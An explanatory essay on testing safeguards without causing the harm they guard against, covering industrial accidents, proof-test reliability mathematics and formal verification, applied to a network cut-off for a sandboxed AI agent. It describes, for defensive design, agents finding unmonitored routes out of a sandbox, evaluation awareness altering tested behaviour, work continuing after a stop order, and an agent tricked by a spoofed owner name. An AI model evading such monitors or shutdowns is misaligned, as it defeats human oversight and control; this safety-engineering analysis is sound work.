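# How to test a safeguard without causing the harm it guards against

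## Why safeguards are hard to test

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent or limit a specific harm. Many safeguards sit idle for years and act only in an emergency, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the valves that seal an oil well in a blowout, or the software that halts an AI agent when it exceeds its permissions. The most direct test would be to create the emergency, but that is usually unacceptable. So engineers test with substitutes, reason from calculations and proofs, or expose a small part of the live system to real conditions. Each of these methods leaves something untested, and a fault there can go unnoticed until the emergency comes.

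On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, with petrol. The tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the petrol level in the control room and set off alarms as the level rose. An independent switch higher up was meant to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm. The gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, and the switch did not work when the petrol reached it. By 5:37 petrol was running out of the vents in the roof. The vapour exploded just after six, injuring more than 40 people but killing no one, and the fire lasted five days.

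The switch on Tank 912 failed partly because of its test lever, according to *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain. If the petrol rose too high, a lid floating on it would lift a weight hanging from the switch and trigger the shutdown. Filling a tank that high to test the switch would bring it close to overflowing, so the manufacturer added a lever that a technician could raise to set off the alarm circuit instead. The lever also had a lower position, useful only in tanks where the switch guards against a low level. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever level between tests, but the maintenance contractor's staff seem to have thought it was only meant to prevent tampering, and they never fitted it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position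 or free to drop into it.

The switch could pass its test and still leave the tank unprotected. The technician tested the alarm circuit by moving a lever, without using petrol or the floating lid. A pass didn't show whether the switch would work after the technician let go of the lever. The manufacturer later added a pin to keep the lever from dropping.

### Detect, decide, act

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard is actually needed. At Buncefield, the demand occurred once, when petrol in the tank reached the height of the high-level switch.

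Safeguards take several forms. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents a dangerous action unless a condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with its door open. A tripwire is a preset condition that, when it occurs, raises an alarm or forces a stop. A shutdown mechanism lets an authorised person or device stop a running system. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A control protocol is a set of monitoring, limits and human checks meant to keep an AI system safe even if it misbehaves. These forms overlap. The Buncefield switch, for example, was a tripwire joined to a shutdown mechanism.

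A safeguard must detect a condition, decide whether it calls for action, and act. In a chemical plant, sensors detect the condition, a logic unit decides, and shutdown valves act. People can fill any of these roles, and one part can fail while the others work. In unstable airline landing approaches, the part that fails is the decision. Pilots have instruments that show the approach is unstable, aircraft that can climb away from it, and rules that require them to do so, yet they break off only about 3% of these approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation figure that Perez cites.

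### Two ways to fail

A safeguard can fail to act when it is needed or act unnecessarily. Perez illustrates both failures with the red button beside an escalator. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. But pressing the button unnecessarily can also injure riders, because the emergency stop takes effect at once. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

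Engineers label the two failures by their usual consequences. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls a failure "dangerous" if it may keep the system from working and "safe" if it may cause a needless stop, or spurious trip. These labels suit a petrol tank, where a needless stop delays a delivery, better than a chemical reactor, where an abrupt halt can itself set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Operators therefore shut such plants down in a fixed order.

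A tester has to try harmless situations as well as harmful ones, because a switch that fires at every touch would pass any test that included only emergencies.

### Hidden faults

When a safeguard stops something needlessly, the mistake is obvious at once. But a fault that would keep an idle safeguard from acting may stay hidden until the safeguard is needed or tested, unless the equipment's self-checks catch it. The longer a safeguard goes without a test, the more likely it is to have developed such a fault, and the higher its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that it does not work when needed.

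The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon carried faults of this kind on 20 April 2010, when the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and 11 people died. On the seabed stood a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams that can close off a well. Its last resort was an automatic "deadman" system, designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well if the rig lost contact with the preventer. Either of two control pods could set it off, so that one could fail without harm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) traced wiring faults in both:

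- In the blue pod, bad wiring had drained a battery that the pod could not work without.
- In the yellow pod, two coils that should have opened a valve together worked against each other. The pod probably fired on the day only because another flat battery had knocked out one of the coils.

The ram then closed only part of the way, because the pipe had buckled off centre. Nobody on the rig had known about the wiring. At the time, neither US regulations nor industry guidance called for testing the deadman system, although a 2003 study for the US regulator had warned that the only sign of a failed system would be its "failure to operate when needed".

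Even sabotage of a safeguard can go unnoticed. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Perez reports that it was discovered only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

### Why tests miss faults

The usual remedy is the periodic test, a scheduled functional test for hidden faults, which industry calls a "proof test". HSE has observed that these tests sometimes leave faults in place, and gives five reasons. Some of the examples here are HSE's.

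1. The test would destroy the part. A canister of explosion-suppressing powder works once, so nobody can fire it and keep it.
2. The process is running. Closing a valve completely, to see whether it will, stops the flow that the plant needs.
3. The test would expose workers to another hazard, such as high pressure or toxic or flammable material. Overfilling a petrol tank on purpose would do that.
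4. Nobody can test for the fault directly. A seal may hold at every temperature a tester can safely produce and give way only in a fire.
5. The method is too weak. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians checked a high-level alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably kept the alarm from working, and the rod hid it. In 2005 the equipment overfilled, the alarm stayed silent, and an explosion followed.

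Operators can overcome some of these obstacles with money and care. They can stop the plant for a day, or fire one canister from a batch and judge the rest by it. A weak test method is worse than these obstacles in one respect, because it produces a pass that goes into the records. The alarm's manufacturer had recommended raising the liquid in the float's chamber, which would have tested the float as well as the contact above it.

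Duplicate equipment makes it easy to overlook a weak test. After the Macondo blowout, new industry guidance called for a function test of the whole deadman system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that a blowout preventer with Deepwater Horizon's faulty wiring could have passed this test as long as its batteries were fresh, because one working control pod can complete the sequence, and the crew would see the same result whether one pod worked or both. The manufacturer's factory procedure tested each pod separately, and a pod with the faulty wiring could not have passed.

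The same gap affects PFD calculations. Engineers typically assume that the periodic test reveals every dangerous hidden fault. The share it actually reveals is called its test coverage, and if coverage is lower than they assumed, the safeguard is less reliable than they calculated.

### What a safe test replaces

The rod at Texas City and the lever at Buncefield both stood in for rising liquid. Every test that avoids the harm uses some substitute of this sort. The tester may replace the hazard, as with the lever; the action, for instance by lighting a lamp instead of closing the shutdown valve; the surroundings, by using a closed test network instead of the internet; or the whole system, by using a model. Whatever the tester replaces stays untested. Substitutes are often the only option, but a pass is worth little until one knows what the tester replaced and whether the feared fault could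 be in that part.

The main methods differ in what they replace:

- A proof shows by mathematics that a described design must behave in a certain way; the description replaces the device.
- A mock is a substitute for a real component that returns prepared answers and records how other components called it.
- A stand-in is a harmless object that the safeguard should treat as the real hazard.
- A replay feeds recorded activity to a safeguard or a model and observes the response. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, measures how an AI agent responds to a shutdown request at a chosen point of a recorded conversation.
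- A replica is a separate copy or scale model of the system, in which testers can let the hazard occur.
- A canary release puts a change into a small part of the live system first.

A canary release is the most realistic test because it differs from a full release only in scale, but any harm it causes is real. At the other extreme, a proof can cover every case that its description of the system allows without running anything.

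Safeguards on AI are harder to test because a capable AI agent may notice that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change what it does. A poor substitute for the real situation can therefore alter the behaviour being tested, as well as leave out something that matters.

### A cut-off for an AI agent

A small safeguard of this newer kind might stop an AI agent that leaves its sandbox. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands and open network connections as well as write text. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep what runs in it away from everything outside. In this example, a company runs an agent in a sandbox and allows it to contact only a short list of addresses. All the agent's traffic should pass through one gateway, where a monitor tracks the connections. If a connection goes to an address off the list, a rule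 classifies the agent as having left its sandbox, and a cut-off stops the agent and everything it started.

The parts follow current official advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the US agencies issued after AI agents under test had got into outside systems, recommends a strict list of permitted connections, a monitored gateway and a way to stop an agent quickly. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) places the monitor and the controls outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter them. Lu also points out that a narrow rule, such as a network policy that blocks an address, can work without any understanding of the agent's plans.

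Each part can break in either direction.

| Part | Faults that let the agent carry on | Faults that stop it needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: the monitor | It has crashed or lost its data; some traffic bypasses the gateway; a permitted address passes traffic on to a forbidden one | It ascribes another program's connection to the agent |
| Decide: the rule | The list is too wide; someone left the rule in a mode that only records; the alarm waits for a person who is away | The list lacks an address that the task requires |
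| Act: the cut-off | It lacks permission to stop the agent; programs, helper agents or scheduled tasks run on; passwords and keys stay valid | It obeys someone with no right to give the order; it halts unrelated work |

These faults are less random than a flat battery, because agents can find and exploit them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect this to happen frequently with misconfigurations. An agent may get through a gap in the gateway that ordinary traffic would never touch.

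The cut-off deserves the most suspicion, because an agent's work can continue after the agent is stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of Joshi's own harness, the program that turns a model's replies into actions. In one mode, a stop order during a 30-second command immediately produced the report "aborted before completion", but the command still ran to the end in all three runs. A tester who read only the report would have recorded a success. Lu describes a worse case, in which a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a new task when the signal stops, so stopping the agent triggers further activity. The controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. Afterwards, a separate checker should look for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works, instead of trusting the component that gave the order.

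Needless stops also happen here. Perez describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The obvious way to test this cut-off fully would be to release a real agent onto the real internet and see whether everything stops. That test could cause harm even if the cut-off works perfectly, because a cut-off only ends activity that is still under the company's control. Lu warns that if the agent has already changed another organisation's system or sent data away by the time the rule fires, shutting it down may not undo that.

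## How much a test record can show

Suppose the company triggers its cut-off a hundred times and the agent stops every time. How much that record shows depends on how fast hidden faults appear, how long they stay hidden, which of them the tests could have revealed, and how many tests there were. Process engineers have quantified these factors for decades, mostly for valves and sensors, and the mathematics is short.

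### From test interval to probability

Take a single device, such as a shutdown valve, that develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate λ. A technician tests it at intervals of T and repairs whatever the test reveals. Just after a test the device works, so its PFD is zero. After a time t, the chance that a fault has appeared is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt while that product stays below about 0.1. The PFD therefore climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, and its average is half the peak:

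PFD = λT/2

A single fault is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, which leads to the same result.

*Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) works through a system with a dangerous failure rate (λ) of 1.6 per million hours, or about one dangerous fault in 71 years. With yearly tests, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.007, so the system would fail on about 7 demands in 1,000. If the same equipment is tested every ten years, the average PFD is 0.07.

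Industry uses these averages to grade safeguards into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each level after that is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers 0.0001 down to 0.00001. Green and Bell's system reaches SIL 2 if the operator tests it every year, but only SIL 1 if the tests are two years apart.

Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate d gives the accident rate, dλT/2. If a demand comes once in ten years, the yearly-tested system allows about one accident in 1,400 years. The formula assumes that tests are much more frequent than demands. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that d × T should be far below 1, since otherwise a real emergency is likely to expose the fault before a test does.

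The rate λ is estimated by counting failures. In another of Green and Bell's examples, 750 devices run for ten years and have 14 dangerous failures, which gives about 2 per ten million device-hours. But people can count only the failures they notice. If no periodic test can reveal a certain fault, it will be missing from λ too, and the calculated PFD will be too low.

### The part that no test exercises

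Let c be the test coverage, the share of dangerous hidden faults that the periodic test reveals. Those faults last half the ordinary interval T₁ on average. The others stay until a full test or a replacement removes them, at the longer interval T₂. The average becomes:

PFD = cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

Green and Bell calculate this for a component with λ = 1 in ten million per hour and yearly tests:

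| Years between full tests or replacements | PFD at 100% coverage | PFD at 90% | PFD at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00044 | 0.00044 | 0.00044 |
| 5 | 0.00044 | 0.00061 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 0.00044 | 0.00083 | 0.0024 |

At 90% coverage over ten years, the untested tenth of the faults contributes slightly more than the tested nine tenths. At 50% coverage, the untested half contributes ten times as much as the tested half, and the component drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2 even though it has passed every test.

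Running a partial test more often doesn't help much. In HSE's example, operators can fully close a valve only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With no other test, the valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Closing it partway every three months reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid and lowers the PFD to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test could not lower it below 0.014, because some faults show only when the valve closes fully.

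The least reliable number here is c, the test's coverage. Engineers estimate it by listing the ways a device can fail and judging which of them the test would catch. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems* puts actual coverage between under 60% and 99%, depending on the method. The list can contain only failures that somebody has thought of, but a careful engineer adds an allowance for the rest. In HSE's example, "other unknown failures" make up more than a third of the valve's failure rate.

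### The risk of the test itself

So far the arithmetic favours testing as often as possible. That changes if a test can cause harm. Let r be the probability that one test does so. Tests at intervals of T then cause harm at a rate of r/T, and the total is:

harm rate = dλT/2 + r/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval, T = √(2r/(dλ)), where the two terms are equal.

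As an invented example, suppose a demand comes once in ten years (d = 0.1 per year), λ is 0.02 per year, and one test in a thousand causes an accident as bad as the one the safeguard should prevent. The best interval between tests is then one year, which gives a harm rate of 0.002 per year, or one accident in 500 years. The harm rate would be six times as high with monthly tests and 2.6 times as high with a test every five years.

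In *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues studied the valves that shut off steam from a boiling-water nuclear reactor. From a year of event reports covering 30 reactors, they estimated that each test had about a 7% chance of upsetting the reactor enough to require a shutdown. Each upset carries a small risk of damage to the core. The risk from tests equalled the risk from undetected faults when the valves were tested about every 50 days. Testing more often than that added more risk than it removed, and at least one plant was testing every two weeks.

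Tests also wear equipment out, and a safeguard may be out of service while its test runs. *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981) applied the same algebra to lost service, with the length of the test in place of r. For a four-hour test and a λ of 3 failures per million hours, the best interval is 1,633 hours, a little over two months. A rough estimate of λ is enough. If the true rate were about three times higher, testing every 1,633 hours would make the device's total unavailable time less than 20% longer than under the best possible schedule.

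Sometimes no live test is worth its risk. Suppose the device in the invented example is replaced every ten years. Without any tests, it would allow an average of about 0.1 accidents in that time, and one test at the halfway point would cut this to 0.05. A test with more than a one-in-20 chance of causing an accident would therefore cause more accidents, on average, than it prevented.

The case against a live test is even stronger if the test creates the full hazard with nothing else in place to stop it, because it can then find a fault only by causing the accident. Without the test, some faulty safeguards would have been replaced before they were ever needed. Repeating the test can therefore only add accidents, so it can reduce harm only if the tester makes them less severe, for instance by clearing the site first.

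### Counting successes

Often nobody knows λ or r, and the only evidence is a run of successes. If a safeguard fails on each demand with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give such a run at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. Once n is above 30 or so, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

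The hundred clean trials of the cut-off are therefore consistent with a PFD as high as 0.03. Showing a PFD below 0.01 takes 300 clean tests, and showing one below 0.0001 takes 30,000. A valve tested once a year would take 300 years to complete 300 tests, so engineers pool the records of many similar valves. Software can be tested faster, since a script that triggers the cut-off once a minute would finish 30,000 trials in three weeks.

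Every success in the record has to be real. The three stop orders in Joshi's test, for example, count as failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the same rule and warns that a count of zero harms means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Tests run before a failure also can't simply be added to those run after it. The developers will presumably repair the fault, but the repaired version is a new system, and the repair may have introduced another fault.

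### Very low failure rates

Software does not wear out, so λ has no direct counterpart in it. A design fault is present from the start but causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs arrives. The failure probability describes how often such a combination occurs in use.

Two papers from 1993 show how little testing can prove about very rare failures of this kind. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement typical of aircraft controls, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate would average about ten billion hours between failures, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

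Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer revises an initial belief as evidence arrives. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further time t. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

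Finding and fixing faults does not remove this limit, because testers find the faults that cause frequent errors first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

These arguments apply most strongly to systems that work continuously. An aircraft's controls may process ten inputs a second and could fail on any of them. A safeguard faces few demands, so its requirement is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing their requirement takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month, if each test lasts a tenth of a second. They add that slow systems usually need longer for each test, and that someone must check every answer.

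Even so, some safeguard requirements are too strict to confirm by testing. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test a second.

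### Evidence from outside the tests

There may be evidence that a system is sound before anyone tests it, such as the developers' good record or their close analysis of the code. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in 1993 but thought such evidence was worth less than people hoped. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that observer should still allow a one-in-12 chance that the next system falls short.

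Another approach is to ask how likely the software is to have no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes to test a theory of certification built on this. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program is free of faults, the chance that it handles any number of demands without failing is at least 90%. A clean test record then adds confidence about the other 10%. This approach suits software better than λ does, but the assessor has to justify the 90%.

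Conservative Bayesian methods try to keep such beliefs from going beyond the evidence. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable belief consistent with that statement. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor is 90% sure that a safeguard's PFD is at most 0.0001 and claims nothing more. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that it handles all of the next 1,000 demands is 81%. After 3,000 clean tests, their formula raises this to 89%. An observer who started with no opinion would get 75% from the same tests.

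In the formula's worst case, the remaining 10% of belief is all on a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0004. This value is the worst because a safeguard with a much higher PFD would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a much lower PFD would rarely fail later.

In this example the assessor's prior confidence contributes more to the conclusion than the 3,000 tests do. This is usual when a requirement is strict, so the main question becomes whether that confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what people could show. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but doubt then shifted to the test equipment and the program that judges each result.

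### Several safeguards, one fault

If one safeguard cannot be shown to be good enough, a designer can use two. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidance assumed safety-critical software could never have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) lower than 0.0001, and so encouraged designers to use separate safeguards. Two independent safeguards, each with a PFD of 0.001, would fail together once in a million demands, and a few thousand tests of each would support the 0.001 figure.

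Everything depends on the word "independent". A common-cause failure is one in which a single fault or event disables several safeguards. For two identical devices, either of which is enough, the formula in NTNU's *Shock model*, a teaching page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, becomes:

PFD = (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

Here β is the share of faults that disable both devices. In Green and Bell's system with yearly tests, one device alone has a PFD of 0.007. If the two devices never shared a fault, the pair's PFD would be over 100 times lower. If β were just 5% (an invented figure), the pair's PFD would be only about 17 times lower, and most of the remaining risk would come from shared faults.

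Testing can create such a fault. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of an operator who closes two normally open valves for a test and forgets to reopen them.

Software designers have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write different versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that diversity brings some gain over a single version.

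The size of the gain is hard to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If the tester then assumed that the versions fail independently, the system would look hundreds of times safer than it is.

### Tests that differ from real demands

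The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the demands the safeguard will face. If the technicians at Texas City had pushed the float up with a rod 3,000 times, the result would have bounded only the chance that the alarm fails in that kind of test. This is hard to fix when demands are rare, because nobody has a large collection of real emergencies to sample from.

For the AI cut-off, a script might open a connection to a forbidden address 3,000 times, with the cut-off stopping the agent each time. The bound is then 0.1% for direct connections. If 5% of real escapes go through a permitted address that forwards traffic, and the monitor misses them all, the true PFD is at least 5%, however many direct connections are tested. If the software always responds to the same input in the same way, repeating an identical test 3,000 times gives no more evidence than running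 it once.

Tests can also depend on one another in less obvious ways, for instance if one failure makes the next more likely. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change a conservative estimate considerably.

A system that adapts causes a different problem, because its behaviour under test may not be a sample of its later behaviour. Developers can cause this by adjusting a monitor until it passes a fixed set of tests, and an AI agent can cause it through evaluation awareness. The 5% in the example is also an average over escapes that take one route or another by chance. An agent that looks for gaps and finds the unmonitored route can use it every time, so the cut-off's PFD against that agent is close to 1, however well the cut-off performed in tests.

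## Formal proofs of safeguards and shutdown mechanisms

A formal proof covers every situation that its description of the safeguard allows, rather than only those that testers tried, and it does not require running anything. To produce one, an engineer describes the safeguard and its surroundings mathematically, states a property that should always hold, and derives it from the description for every possible input.

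In most current work, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, checks each step of the derivation. A proof can cover far more cases than any test. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a program ends normally, without memory errors, for every input smaller than 64 MB and every response allowed by the description of the operating system. These proofs still assume that the descriptions of the processor and Linux are accurate.

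### A proof for the network cut-off

The cut-off for a sandboxed AI agent is simple enough to prove by hand. Suppose the gateway is always in one of two modes, armed or tripped, and keeps a set C of the agent's open connections. At the start it is armed and C is empty. Four kinds of event can follow:

1. The agent asks for a permitted address while the gateway is armed. The gateway adds the connection to C.
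2. The agent asks for a forbidden address while the gateway is armed. The gateway switches to tripped and empties C in the same step.
3. A connection ends, and the gateway removes it from C.
4. The agent asks for any address while the gateway is tripped. The gateway refuses, and nothing changes.

The property to prove is that whenever the gateway is tripped, no connection is open, meaning C is empty. Logicians call a property that holds in every reachable state an invariant. The usual way to prove an invariant is to show that it holds at the start and that no event can break it.

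At the start the gateway is armed, so the property holds whatever C contains. The first event leaves the gateway armed, so the property still holds. The second empties C. The third only removes connections, so if C is empty, it stays empty. The fourth changes nothing. So no sequence of events, however long, can produce a tripped gateway with an open connection. An agent that chooses among 100 addresses 20 times can produce 10^40 different sequences, and the proof covers them all. The agent's intelligence makes no difference, because the agent can only choose which event comes next.

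Suppose the agent can also start a helper program. The gateway records the helper's connections in a separate set, H, but a trip still empties only C. The company wants both sets to be empty after a trip, so the proof now fails at the second event. The failure yields a counterexample in which the helper connects to a permitted address, the agent asks for a forbidden one, the gateway trips, and the helper's connection stays open. An engineer can repair the design by making a trip empty both sets and making a tripped gateway refuse helpers' connections too. The proof then succeeds as before.

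The failed proof exposes the design fault before anything runs, but only if someone thinks to include helpers in the description. Without H, the proof would succeed and the real connection would stay open, much as Joshi's harness reported a command as aborted when it had run to the end.

The description also treats tripping and closing as a single instant. Real software needs time to close a connection, and during that time the property is false. The engineer would then have to prove something like "every connection closes within two seconds", which requires further assumptions about the speed of the operating system. If the gateway freezes before it trips, the invariant still holds, because it restricts only what is true after the gateway has tripped. That a safeguard eventually acts is what computer scientists call a liveness property, and it needs a separate proof.

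### Proofs in use

If a description of a system has a limited number of states, a program called a model checker can visit all of them, so nobody has to devise a proof. Railway engineers use this method on interlockings, the signalling logic that keeps two trains from receiving conflicting routes. Cloud engineers use it on the protocols that keep copies of data in agreement, usually to check a design before they write the software. One of these protocols, Raft, has a published formal specification, but programmers still make mistakes when they turn it into code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, published by Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, argues that the finished system is only as reliable as the programmers' assumptions.

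A proof can also cover the code itself. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart, and a sandbox may depend on it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its C code matches its specification. It has only about 10,000 lines of C, and the method has worked best on small, critical components like it.

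A safeguard can often be much smaller than the system it guards. Control engineers sometimes pair a complicated controller that nobody can prove correct with a simple monitor that has been proved correct, and the monitor takes over when the controller nears a limit. According to Lu, this can work for AI because checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the original task. For example, a verifier can check whether a process is still running without being able to do what the process does. Lu adds that some safety properties are not easier to check in this way.

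*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies the idea to solvers, programs that search for answers to logical problems. AI agents wrote checkers for the solvers' answers and proved the checkers correct, so users do not have to trust the solver. Users still have to trust the specifications, and independent reviewers found defects in those, some of them in published standards. Users also have to trust the code that reads the input and prints the verdict, because a bug there could produce a wrong verdict even if the checker is correct.

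### Faults around the proved part

The best evidence on where formally verified software fails comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They read code and ran tests on three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. All three systems spread data over several servers and came with machine-checked proofs.

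| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's request always arrives whole, and crashed when only part of it arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report that any program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | Chapar had a check that could never fail |

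The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. The faults the researchers did find were mostly in a few hundred lines of code and specification around the proofs.

Bugs in the verification tools and specifications are especially worrying for a safeguard, because the system can behave normally even when its proof guarantees nothing. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the proving program had crashed. The copy of that program in IronFleet's download did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries, and the build tool then accepted programs that asserted a falsehood.

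The other specification bug shows that a proof can cover less than its readers expect. If the network delivers the same request twice, a server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behaviour, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and had never counted the behaviour as part of the property they proved.

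Engineers can usefully test a specification by changing the code on purpose. For example, an engineer could delete the step that empties H when the cut-off trips, then check whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification does not constrain helpers.

Three prototypes are a small sample. Jones (2017) argues in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources, rather than with unproved systems. Fonseca and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their study can't show whether proof was the best use of the developers' time.

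Cryptographic software used in practice has similar faults. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by a developer of libcrux, reports that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unproved wrappers and interfaces while large proved components stayed free of them. Both accounts describe bugs in unproved code, but the four vulnerabilities in specifications and proofs show that the proved part needs outside review too.

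Engineers can also test running software against a proved specification. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) does this for software that decides which actions an AI system may take. Within the first 188 random inputs, the comparison found a defect at the boundary between two subsystems that ordinary tests had missed. The paper also reports agreement on seven properties, each tested on at least 10,000 random inputs. By the rule of three, the rate of disagreement on each property is below about 0.03% for random inputs, with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to inputs that an agent chooses.

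### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the labour it required, but AI has greatly weakened that objection. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process in which one tool translates production cryptographic code into Lean and AI provers complete the proofs.

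In one demonstration, ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blog post kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attack on it with about 105 million automatically generated inputs. The proved code had no memory faults, but two faults turned up outside it:

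- Nobody had proved anything about the part that reads the headers of archive files. A 156-byte file claiming to contain an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash.
- The software that runs every Lean program added 24 bytes to a requested size without checking that the sum would fit. For the largest possible request the sum wrapped round to 23 bytes, so the program could write far past the space it had reserved.

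The second fault is the more serious for anyone relying on proofs, because it lay in software that every compiled Lean program uses.

Using AI to write proofs does not remove the need to state the right property. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI provers exposed 23 faulty entries while attempting two collections of programming problems. Nine had the wrong logic in the specification and five lacked a necessary condition. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger programs, let AI agents try to prove that a specification was false or contradictory. Their attempts exposed 38 defective specifications in 9 of its 43 released programs. AI can therefore help to find bad specifications as well as write proofs. But a contradiction is easier to find than an omission, and omitting the set H would not have created a contradiction.

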